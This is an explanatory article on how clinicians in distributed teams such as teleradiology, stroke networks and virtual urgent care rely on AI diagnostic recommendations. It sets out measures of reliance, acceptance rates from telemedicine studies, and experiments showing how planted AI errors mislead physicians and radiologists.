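# Reliance on shared AI diagnostic recommendations in distributed clinical teams

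## What does it mean for a distributed clinical team to share an AI diagnosis?

Diagnostic artificial intelligence (AI) is software that looks for signs of disease in medical data, most often in images such as X-rays and computed tomography (CT) scans, and passes its result to the clinicians who look after the patient. Those clinicians often work in different places. An emergency doctor orders a scan, a radiologist in another town reads it, and a specialist somewhere else may decide on the treatment. A distributed clinical team is a group of clinicians who share a patient but work at different sites or at different hours. When such a team receives an AI result, members who never speak to one another may act on it, and some members may not know it exists. Researchers have mostly studied the simpler case of one clinician reading cases with an AI's help, so many conclusions about teams are inferred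 from studies of individuals.

### One head CT, from the scanner to the treatment

A hypothetical 74-year-old woman on blood thinners falls at home and arrives at two in the morning at a small hospital with a CT scanner but no radiologist on site. Round-the-clock on-site radiology is far from the norm, according to *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies*, and smaller trauma centres often depend on teleradiology, the reading of scans by a radiologist elsewhere, when they decide whether to keep or transfer a patient. The emergency doctor examines the woman, finds her confused and orders a head CT to look for bleeding inside the skull. Nobody has an AI result yet, and the doctor at the bedside knows more about the patient than anyone else will that night.

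The scan goes automatically to an image archive and to the AI tool. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens next at Medica, a British teleradiology company that reads urgent scans for dozens of hospitals. The software computes a probability between 0 and 1 that the scan shows a bleed. If the probability passes a threshold, the remote radiologist sees a flag beside the scan in the worklist and receives an extra image with an overlay around the suspected bleed, but the image does not name the type of bleed.

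The flag can change the woman's care before any human has looked at her scan. At the hospital in *The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation*, radiologists read scans in order of arrival before the AI alerts were introduced, and by urgency afterwards. Other patients' scans presumably wait a little longer. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* notes that reading delays are more frequent on night shifts. A place near the front of the queue therefore helps most at night, when this patient arrives.

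The AI flag is already visible when the remote radiologist opens the scan. She has the images, the referral and perhaps some earlier scans, but she cannot examine the patient or see their confusion getting worse. She is legally responsible for the reading whether or not she used AI, according to *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows*, a 2026 consultation draft from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists. She agrees with the flag and reports a small bleed.

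The emergency doctor then reads that report, which may not show whether the radiologist found the bleed unaided, noticed it because of the overlay, or doubted it but deferred to the AI. The doctor may therefore act on a conclusion the AI influenced without seeing the AI's output. Of the two, only the emergency doctor can return to the bedside and compare the finding with the patient's condition before reversing the blood thinner and arranging a transfer.

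Gipson, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic accuracy of a commercially available deep-learning algorithm in supine chest radiographs*, list several ways hospitals can use the AI output: show it to bedside clinicians at once, show it only to radiologists, use it only to reorder the queue, or combine these. They lean towards letting bedside clinicians see it, because an instant result is most useful to the people treating the patient while the radiologist is still busy. Diagnostic Imaging's *Key Takeaways from Multiple Radiology Societies on AI Assessment and Integration* reports the societies' concern that if AI results simply go into the image archive, referring doctors may open them without knowing how accurate the tool is.

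In the United States, who shares the AI output also depends on the type of product. Under the federal rule that FindLaw reproduces, triage software alerts "a designated list of clinicians", leaves the original image unmarked and takes no scan out of the queue. Whoever draws up that list decides who shares the output. However, *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, 2026) reports that some radiologists in a US teleradiology network said the output sometimes reached them too late to be useful.

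### Other arrangements of distributed care

In teleradiology, a radiologist reads the images away from the patient. In a stroke network, which connects a small hospital to a specialist centre, clinicians at the two sites also share the decision. The local doctor and the distant stroke specialist may both receive the same AI alert while they decide on treatment and transfer. The local doctor can examine the patient in person, while the specialist has only the images and perhaps a video link.

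In virtual urgent care, a clinician sees a patient who is at home over video. An AI tool may collect the symptoms and propose a diagnosis before the call begins. The clinician cannot physically examine the patient, and another clinician who takes over the next day may have only a note of the visit.

A chain of clinics may use one AI tool at every branch, for instance to check photographs of the retina. Each patient may see only one clinician, so clinicians share little within a case, but every branch depends on the same software. By contrast, some screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, ideally without knowing each other's opinion, because each may catch what the other misses. An AI tool can replace one reader, or both readers can see its output.

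### One output for several people, one tool for many sites

"Shared" can thus mean that several people see or act on one AI result about one patient, as the radiologist and the emergency doctor do in the example. A second opinion protects the patient only if the second person could have reached a different answer, but two clinicians who start from the same wrong overlay may well make the same mistake (a correlated error).

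Sharing an AI diagnosis can also mean that many sites use the same tool, so a weakness in the software recurs in different patients, among staff who have never met. The Medica audit shows how hard this can be to notice locally. Pettet and colleagues drew a random sample from some 27,000 head CTs that 44 hospitals had sent over four months. In the 1,315 scans analysed, the auditors found 16 bleeds that the tool had missed, so at least 28 of the hospitals contributed no missed bleed to the sample. Staff at any of those hospitals would have found no misses in their own share of the sample. The pattern appeared when all the sites were pooled. Nine of the 16 missed bleeds were subarachnoid haemorrhages, which are bleeds in the space around the brain, and the auditors described eight of those nine as small or tiny.

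A teleradiology company with one AI tool has both kinds of sharing at once.

### How often the tool is right

Whether clinicians should follow a tool depends on its accuracy, which they measure in several easily confused ways. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the tool flags. The Medica auditors found bleeds in 112 scans, and the tool had flagged 96 of them, or 85.7%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the tool leaves unflagged. The tool left 1,134 of the 1,203 scans without bleeds unflagged, or 94.3%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the disease. The tool flagged 165 scans, and the auditors confirmed bleeds in 96 of them, or 58.2%.

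A radiologist should therefore expect about four in ten of this tool's flags to be false alarms, even though it correctly passes over 94% of scans without a bleed. The proportion of false alarms grows as the disease becomes rarer. The Royal College of Radiologists wants every AI result to come with the tool's sensitivity and specificity, or the counts used to calculate them. For someone looking at a flag, the positive predictive value (the share of flags that are correct) would be more useful.

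The Medica figures call for some caution. A single auditor judged each scan and saw the AI output before recording a verdict, so the figures measure agreement with a radiologist rather than with a proven diagnosis. Every author worked for Medica or for Qure.ai, which makes the tool.

### Reliance, and how it goes wrong

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. A person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. An emergency doctor with a deteriorating patient and no radiologist awake could easily be in that position.

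For clinical teams, it is useful to define reliance more strictly, as letting the AI's output determine the decision. A radiologist who reports a bleed the AI flagged, but would have reported it anyway, has agreed with the AI without relying on it. The AI can be right or wrong, and the clinician can follow or reject it, so there are four possible outcomes. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring it when it is right.

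| | Clinician follows the AI | Clinician rejects the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the evidence warrants, is one cause of over-reliance. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) notes that time pressure and heavy workload make it more likely. It can lead clinicians to act on a wrong suggestion (an error of commission), such as by reporting a bleed where the tool has outlined a harmless calcification, or to miss something because the system did not flag it (an error of omission). AHRQ also describes automation complacency, a related problem in which people monitor a system poorly when it is highly reliable and so miss its few mistakes.

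Clinicians need calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how likely the AI is to be right in the case at hand. Simply trusting it less would produce more under-reliance. At Medica, movement during the scan accounted for 21 of the 69 false alarms. A radiologist with calibrated trust would discount a flag on a blurred scan, and the absence of a flag would not reassure her much if she suspected a tiny subarachnoid bleed. Calibrating trust seems to be difficult in practice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians and found that experienced clinicians generally trusted AI less than juniors did, which is reasonable if they have less to gain from it. Individual clinicians, however, often could not tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

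### Measuring reliance with a first judgement

The four outcomes are an imperfect measure of reliance, because "follows" includes people who had already reached the same answer by themselves. Researchers therefore ask for a judgement before showing the AI's advice and for a final decision afterwards. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance can be inferred only when the first judgement and the advice differ.

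Two measures follow, which Raees and Papangelis trace to work by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first judgements that the clinician corrects after right advice.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of right first judgements that the clinician keeps against wrong advice.

A perfect score on both would be 100%. Suppose that a radiologist reads ten invented head CTs in this way:

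| Case | Truth | First judgement | AI | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bleed | Bleed | Bleed | Bleed |
| 2 | No bleed | No bleed | No bleed | No bleed |
| 3 | No bleed | No bleed | No bleed | No bleed |
| 4 | Bleed | No bleed | Bleed | Bleed |
| 5 | Bleed | No bleed | Bleed | Bleed |
| 6 | No bleed | Bleed | No bleed | No bleed |
| 7 | Bleed | No bleed | Bleed | No bleed |
| 8 | Bleed | Bleed | No bleed | Bleed |
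| 9 | No bleed | No bleed | Bleed | Bleed |
| 10 | Bleed | No bleed | No bleed | No bleed |

In cases 4 to 7, the radiologist's first answer was wrong and the AI was right. She corrected her answer in three of the four, so her relative AI reliance is 75%. In case 7 she kept her wrong answer, which is under-reliance. In cases 8 and 9, her first answer was right and the AI was wrong. She kept her answer in case 8 but adopted the AI's in case 9, so her relative self-reliance is 50%. Case 9 is also an error of commission.

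Simpler statistics would hide most of this. Her final decision matches the AI's in eight cases out of ten, which looks like heavy reliance, but in four of those eight she had reached the same answer before seeing the AI's. Her accuracy rises from five correct to seven, so the AI helped overall, but the total does not show that it also led her to abandon a correct reading. In case 10 she missed a bleed unaided, but without the record of her first judgement this would look like an error of omission, a bleed missed because the AI did not flag it.

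The 50% rests on only two cases. More accurate tools generally leave fewer wrong recommendations to study, so some experimenters control the advice themselves. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 12 used simulated AI and only two took place in real clinical settings. Among the 18 that looked at what clinicians did with the advice, the most common measure was agreement with the AI, which doesn't distinguish clinicians who relied on the advice from those who would have reached the same conclusion without it.

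The better measures are even harder to obtain in live practice. Researchers need to know what the clinician predicted before seeing the AI's output. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes this assumption explicit. The Royal College of Radiologists wants the AI analysis to be ready before the radiologist starts to read, and asks only trainees to look independently first. There are good practical reasons for that order, but a department that follows it will usually have no first judgement to compare with the final report. A distributed team would need even more records. To find out whether the emergency doctor in the example relied on the AI at second hand, researchers would need to know what he thought before he opened the report and what the radiologist thought before she saw the flag.

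## How often do remote clinicians go along with the AI?

Most published rates from telemedicine fall between 57% and 93%. The range is wide partly because researchers count different things as going along with the AI, from giving the same diagnosis to signing an AI-drafted message. Nearly all of these rates measure agreement rather than reliance, including the most detailed ones, which come from a virtual urgent care clinic.

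### An urgent care clinic where the AI takes the history

Cedars-Sinai Connect treats patients in California through a mobile app. Its AI comes from K Health, a technology company that set up the service in a joint venture with the Cedars-Sinai health system. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, compared the AI's recommendations with the physicians' final decisions in 461 visits from the summer of 2024.

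A visit starts with a structured chat in which the patient answers about 25 questions in five minutes. The AI combines the answers with the patient's medical record and gives the patient initial information about conditions with similar symptoms. It also gives the physician a ranked list of diagnoses and suggests prescriptions, laboratory tests and referrals. The physician then sees the patient by video and enters the diagnosis and any orders.

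When the AI's estimated probability that a patient needs an emergency department falls in a middle range, the physician sees only a suggestion to consider sending the patient there. This confidence filter removed 133 of the 639 otherwise usable visits, or about one in five. The study also covered only respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye and dental symptoms, chosen because the AI had done well on these before. The 461 visits were therefore cases on which the AI was fairly likely to do well.

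The physician and the AI agreed in 262 visits, or 56.8%. Agreement required the same type of diagnosis, drug and dose, laboratory tests, and urgent and routine referrals, so one extra urine test counted as disagreement. Looser definitions give higher figures. *Complexities and Questions Toward Artificial Intelligence for Diagnostic Support* (Kueper, 2023) describes an earlier study of 102,059 virtual visits on K Health's platform between October 2022 and January 2023. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026), reports that clinicians in that study chose the AI's top diagnosis in 60.9% of visits and a diagnosis somewhere on its list in 84.2%.

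Four physicians with at least ten years' experience then judged the quality of the Cedars-Sinai decisions in all 199 disagreements and a random 85 of the agreements. The researchers weighted the scores to represent all 461 visits. The reviewers called the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' decisions optimal in 67.1%. They considered 2.8% of the AI's recommendations and 4.6% of the physicians' decisions potentially harmful. The AI scored higher in 20.8% of visits, the physician in 11.3%, and the two tied in the rest.

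The AI's lead was largest for urinary symptoms, where it scored higher in 40.8% of visits and the physician in 9.2%. Physicians tended to lose marks for skipping a useful test or prescribing antibiotics for a viral infection. The AI lost marks for sending patients to the emergency department unnecessarily and for missing things that emerged only during the video call, such as a bleed on the surface of the eye.

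This does not prove that the physicians should have followed the AI. The reviewers knew which recommendations were the AI's because the physicians' came in a different format. They read transcripts but did not watch the video, and they did not know what happened to the patients afterwards. More than half of the disagreements needed a third reviewer. K Health paid for the study, and its employees helped extract and analyse the data and judge the cases, though researchers at Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai designed the study and led the interpretation.

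### Why agreement is not reliance

Physicians at the clinic had to scroll down to see the AI's recommendations, and Zeltzer and colleagues did not know whether they had. Caroline Goldzweig, one of the senior authors, called this the study's major uncertainty in Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025). The 56.8% agreement could therefore reflect heavy reliance, if every physician looked first and copied what they liked, or only two separate opinions coinciding, if no physician scrolled down.

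The 199 disagreements are also hard to interpret. Some physicians may have read the recommendation and rejected it, others may never have seen it, and others may have learned something new from the patient. The AI could also have influenced physicians who never scrolled down. They began their review with a summary of the symptoms the AI had collected, and the patient had already seen the AI's information about possible conditions, so a patient who says it feels like a sinus infection may be repeating what the AI suggested.

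To measure reliance, the clinic would need four records from each visit:

- the physician's first judgement, made after talking to the patient but before seeing the AI's recommendations;
- a viewing log showing whether and when the physician opened them;
- the final decision, including prescriptions, tests and referrals;
- the outcome, such as a laboratory result or a follow-up visit, that shows who was right.

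The Cedars-Sinai researchers had the third of these, and used the reviewers' opinions in place of the fourth.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, which did not involve remote care, clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw the AI's recommendation and then gave a final diagnosis. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and they switched to the AI's answer in 395 of those (79.2%). Because the study recorded diagnoses before and after the advice, its published counts can be used to estimate how often clinicians responded correctly to it. By these estimates, they corrected a wrong first diagnosis after right advice at least 84% of the time (relative AI reliance) and kept a right one against wrong advice about 70% of the time (relative self-reliance). The 70% estimate rests on fewer than 50 assessments, because the AI was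 rarely wrong when the clinician's first diagnosis was right.

In *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, clinicians accepted 56.55% of the AI's suggestions, which is almost exactly the rate of agreement at Cedars-Sinai, though the similarity is a coincidence. The study's suggestions appeared as alerts about a prescription, and every acceptance led to a change, such as adding a missing diagnosis or adjusting a drug. The figure therefore reflects what clinicians did in response to the AI, but it does not show whether the change was correct. This was also not a telemedicine study.

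### Remote clinicians who had the AI's advice in front of them

A few telemedicine studies avoid the scrolling problem by making the AI's advice part of the task. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested 121 US telehealth clinicians in an online experiment. Each clinician judged eight cases from a description of the symptoms and a photograph of the throat. Four cases came with the Modified Centor Score, a familiar checklist for estimating the chance of strep throat, and the other four with an AI prediction and one of three kinds of explanation. The AI was a mock-up that the researchers programmed to be right every time.

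Clinicians agreed with the AI in 63% to 76% of cases, depending on the explanation. The study used only correct advice, so the remaining 24% to 37% were cases of under-reliance, and over-reliance was impossible. The agreements are harder to classify without knowing what each clinician thought before seeing the advice.

Agreeing with the AI did not necessarily determine the patient's care. With AI advice, clinicians wanted a confirmatory test for 40% to 51% of the patients who did not have strep throat, compared with 30% with the checklist. They also said they trusted two of the three AI versions less than the checklist. The comparison with the checklist is somewhat unreliable because clinicians judged different patients with each tool and always used the checklist first.

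Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, studied an arrangement much closer to a distributed team. A Google chatbot interviewed patient actors by text, then drafted a clinical note and a message to the patient with a diagnosis and plan. A primary care physician who had not taken part in the conversation later read the transcript and both drafts. The physician could approve the message, edit it or ask for a follow-up consultation.

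The physicians accepted the chatbot's message, sometimes after editing it, in 93.3% of the 60 scenarios. They accepted messages from nurse practitioners and physician assistants at the same rate, and messages from early-career doctors 80% of the time, so the high rate may have more to do with reviewing someone else's draft than with AI. The chatbot's leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of the scenarios, so the physicians seem to have accepted at least seven messages with a wrong leading diagnosis, though the plans in those messages may still have been sensible.

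The physicians' changes to the chatbot's notes improved the quality of the diagnosis in only 6.7% of scenarios and reduced it in 21.7%. The physicians were using an unfamiliar system with actors as patients, and the researchers acknowledge that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do. Still, a physician's approval was weak evidence that the diagnosis was right.

Acceptance was higher still in a live French service. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) covers three weeks of using Mo, a chatbot that the health insurer Alan added to its medical chat. A general practitioner had to rate every message within 15 minutes of Mo sending it, and could hide it from the patient and take over. Of 1,265 messages, the doctors hid three and rated another 45 (3.6%) as poor.

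The compulsory rating roughly records which messages doctors viewed, although a doctor can click a rating without reading carefully. The bigger problem is that the doctors' ratings were the only check on the chatbot, so if a doctor missed an error, the message was recorded as good. Three messages were hidden, which could be because Mo made few serious mistakes or because the doctors missed some, and there is no way to tell which from the study. Five of the six authors worked for Alan.

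### Studies of trust and of answers

Some related telemedicine studies did not measure reliance. *Clinician-AI Collaboration for Decision Support in Telemedicine* (Harari, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2024) describes a small randomised trial with 20 students who had no medical training. Each wore an augmented-reality headset that displayed a virtual patient in cardiac arrest, and had ten minutes to choose what to do. All of them could ask ChatGPT for help, and half could also speak for one minute to a remote clinician who had access to their ChatGPT conversation.

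Students who spoke to the clinician reported more trust (4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.8) and found the support more useful. Their heart-rate readings weakly suggested lower mental effort. The researchers did not measure how well anyone treated the patient, or whether the students followed correct advice and ignored incorrect advice. At most, the trial suggests that speaking briefly with a clinician makes untrained people at the scene more comfortable with AI guidance, and it offers no evidence on how clinicians respond to AI.

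In *International Telemedicine Program* (June 2026), Hart examined 50 consultations in which frontline clinicians in Africa had asked volunteer physicians, most of them based in the United States, for written advice. Hart entered the same case descriptions into OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, and compared its answers with the physicians'. The AI named a working diagnosis or listed possible ones in 82% of cases, compared with 24% for the physicians. It pointed out warning signs in 52% of cases, compared with 8% for the physicians.

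This study measured answers rather than reliance, because the AI's answers came after the fact and nobody treating the patients could accept or reject them. Hart also did not assess whether either set of answers was correct. A longer answer may be less useful to a clinic that cannot carry out half the tests it lists.

Recent eye-screening studies have a similar gap. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, from Liberia, and *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* both compare the AI's reading of retinal photographs with a reference reading. This comparison can help in deciding whether to buy the software, but it does not show how often clinicians overrule the AI.

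### The rates side by side

| Study | Setting | What the researchers logged | Rate | Was correctness known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeltzer and colleagues | Live virtual urgent care, US | Match on diagnosis and full plan | 56.8% | Reviewers' opinions only, not blinded |
| Earlier K Health study, in Ba Srada and colleagues | Live virtual primary care, US | Match with the AI's top diagnosis, or with any on its list | 60.9%, or 84.2% | No independent check of most visits |
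| Lizée and colleagues | Live medical chat, France | Messages that doctors hid | 3 of 1,265 | Only from the same doctors' ratings |
| Vedadi and colleagues | Simulated remote oversight | Approval of AI-drafted messages, with or without edits | 93.3% | Yes |
| Gomez and colleagues | Online telehealth cases, US | Final answer matching the AI's | 63% to 76% | Yes, the AI was always right |

The correct answer was known only in simulations, so the studies in live services relied on doctors' opinions. None of the five studies recorded the clinician's initial judgement before showing the AI's advice. Ba Srada and colleagues found only six eligible studies of AI in general teleconsultation, two of which were simulations run outside telemedicine services. Comparable acceptance rates from live teledermatology, electronic consultations and remote intensive care are hard to find.

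In radiology, *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* reports override rates of 14.7% to 22.7% for seven AI tools that detect bleeding in the brain. The rate was 18.2% for a tool from Qure.ai, which also makes the tool at Medica. Each product's overall rate does not separate overrides that corrected a false alarm from those that dismissed a real bleed.

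## Why do clinicians accept AI diagnoses that are wrong?

Researchers plant incorrect AI recommendations in simulated cases and watch how individual clinicians respond, because clinicians in a live service usually can't tell at the time which recommendations are wrong.

### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a randomised trial of this kind in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. They reported it in a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and the journal NEJM AI published it in 2026. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), which covered how to evaluate the models' answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, in person or over a video link. They could use ordinary reference material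 and could also choose to read diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

Half the physicians received the recommendations as ChatGPT had written them, while the other 22 received a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from then scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

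Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those whose recommendations contained planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The error-free group also named the correct leading diagnosis in more cases, 90.5% compared with 76.1%, an adjusted gap of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the entire loss came from the cases with wrong advice, at about 28 points in each. On the same assumption, physicians still named the correct leading diagnosis in roughly six out of ten cases where the advice was wrong. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read its advice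 was probably larger than the average suggests.

Because the physicians could ignore ChatGPT, the trial is closer to ordinary practice than an experiment that shows everyone the advice. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but its age matters less here because the researchers planted the errors. The trial shows how physicians respond to a wrong answer, however often the model gives one.

The comparison groups are a bigger limitation. In the critical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) points out that every participant had taken the course, so the trial shows that trained physicians can be misled but not whether the training helped. (The same team has since tested a further remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.) The two groups also differed only in the quality of the advice, and no group worked without ChatGPT. The 14-point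 gap therefore combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. A physician who would have missed the diagnosis anyway still adds to the gap, because someone in the other group had the right answer available.

Other evidence suggests that wrong AI advice can make clinicians less accurate than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced diagnostic accuracy below baseline.

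### Radiologists and a simulated mammography tool

The best-known earlier experiment found a much steeper drop. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

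| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the AI's suggestion was correct, so experience made a clear difference only when it was wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists incorrectly rated more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The inexperienced group was also the most likely to follow a suggested category that was too high, an error that in practice could send a healthy woman for unnecessary tests.

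These percentages do not estimate what happens in a screening programme, because the experiment used no real AI, no patient depended on the readings, and 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of tools in clinical use, as Sánchez notes. Diagnostic Imaging adds that the researchers did not compare the results with those of readings done without AI, so the experiment shares the main weakness of the ChatGPT trial.

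The high error rate certainly exaggerates how many mammograms a real tool would cause radiologists to misread, but it may not exaggerate how readily they follow any one wrong suggestion. Radiologists who see an error every few cases may well become suspicious, while those who see one a month may have grown complacent.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 scans of the brain's blood vessels twice, once with an AI tool and once without. On some scans, the AI falsely identified an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery wall. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With only 30 readings in each group, the lack of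 change among the most experienced readers could be due to chance.

The wider evidence on expertise is more mixed. Two of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed found that experts were less likely than others to follow incorrect advice. Ten studies examined how expertise affected clinicians' responses to AI advice in general. Five found that experts followed it less often than non-experts, and the other five found no clear relationship. Expertise probably protects clinicians to some extent, but a hospital could not safely rely on it.

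AI can also lead clinicians into errors of omission. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The researchers deliberately chose a set of cases with many AI errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

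### Is the problem automation, or just bad information?

In a reply to the Qazi trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the result does not show a bias specific to automation, because physicians reason from the information they have and any inaccurate information would have had this effect. A mislabelled blood sample or a mistaken referral letter would also lower physicians' scores.

Following an imperfect adviser is often sensible, even though it means accepting some wrong diagnoses. Suppose a radiologist working alone reads 80 of 100 scans correctly, an AI tool reads 90 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 26 scans. The tool will be right on 18 of these and the radiologist on eight. If she always follows the tool, she will be right on 90 scans instead of 80, but she will also abandon eight correct readings.

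All eight wrong suggestions she followed count as over-reliance. Yet deferring to the tool was the better policy, unless she could have identified those eight from the scans. Counting the wrong suggestions that clinicians followed therefore cannot establish whether they gave the tool too much weight.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested part of this question by showing chest X-rays with diagnostic advice to radiologists and to physicians in internal and emergency medicine. Human experts had written all the advice, and some of it was inaccurate. The researchers attributed the advice sometimes to an AI system and sometimes to a radiologist. Participants rated the quality of the advice and then made a diagnosis.

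Inaccurate advice made physicians' diagnoses significantly worse, whichever source they believed it came from. Radiologists as a group rated the advice lower when it was labelled as AI, but wrong advice still misled them. The less specialised physicians rated it about the same under either label. If clinicians gave advice extra weight because it came from a machine, the AI label should have made wrong advice more harmful, but there was no clear sign that it did.

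This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, as do two studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues, in which clinicians with negative attitudes to AI accepted advice more often when they believed it came from a person. But the chest X-ray experiment varied only the label, and real AI tools differ from colleagues in other ways that might affect how closely clinicians check the advice. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* notes that physicians often ask a colleague for advice after reviewing the case, and then discuss it. The paper suggests that an automated system is harder to argue with, which could lead physicians to look for evidence that confirms its answer. Its experiment could not test this, because physicians could not discuss the advice from the supposed radiologist either.

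Two of the findings matter for distributed teams even if clinicians are no more likely to follow advice because it comes from a machine. The physicians in internal and emergency medicine were more susceptible to wrong advice than the radiologists were, so if a hospital sends AI flags straight to the bedside, the person least able to recognise a false alarm may see it first. The weak effect of the label also suggests that an AI error could mislead an emergency doctor just as easily once it is in a radiologist's report.

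### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to vary the source and the correctness of the advice independently, and include a group that gets no advice. Physicians would first record their own diagnosis. The researchers would then randomly assign them to receive no advice, correct advice or wrong advice, with the same wording attributed to either an AI or a colleague. Physicians would have to believe that both sources were equally accurate, since it would be reasonable to give more weight to the more accurate one.

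The explanations predict different results when the advice is wrong. The percentages below are invented.

| Condition | Correct final diagnoses if any wrong information has this effect | Correct final diagnoses if automation adds to it |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong advice from a colleague | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong advice from an AI | 60% | 45% |

Wrong AI advice does harm in both columns, but only the gap between the last two rows shows whether automation adds to that harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 15 points, researchers would need about 170 independent readings in each of those two rows, or about 1,500 for a gap of five points. The error group in the Qazi trial had at most 66 encounters with planted errors, and the trial did not include advice from a colleague for comparison.

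A second part of the experiment would have to test the effect of how physicians receive the advice. Some would see it before looking at the case and others afterwards, and some would be able to question its source. The researchers would also log which images, records and references each physician opened. If physicians checked less when the advice came from an AI, even though they were equally likely to follow it, the researchers could detect this complacency from the log but not from the diagnoses alone.

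### A voice assistant with a hidden comparison

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) recorded the AI's suggestions even when the physicians could not see them. This provided a useful comparison that the ChatGPT and mammography experiments lacked.

Thirteen family doctors from Madrid's public health service each held 20 consultations from home with patients played by an LLM, which answered questions aloud and gave simple examination findings on request. The researchers chose difficult cases and asked the doctors not to use outside diagnostic aids. In 140 consultations, selected at random, an assistant made by Medsys AI listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and further questions to ask. In the other 120, the assistant ran with its suggestions hidden.

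The assistant was useful overall. After adjustment, the doctors included the correct diagnosis among the up to three they could submit in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant.

To look for over-reliance, the researchers took the consultations in which the AI's main suggestion was wrong and counted how often the doctor's first diagnosis matched it. The doctor made the same mistake in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) when the suggestion was visible and in 19 of 47 (40.4%) when it was hidden. The doctor and the AI had heard the same conversation, so a question the doctor failed to ask could have misled both.

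*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with breast imaging residents, counts every answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. All 29 shared mistakes in the Madrid consultations would count as automation bias under that rule, though many would probably have happened without the assistant.

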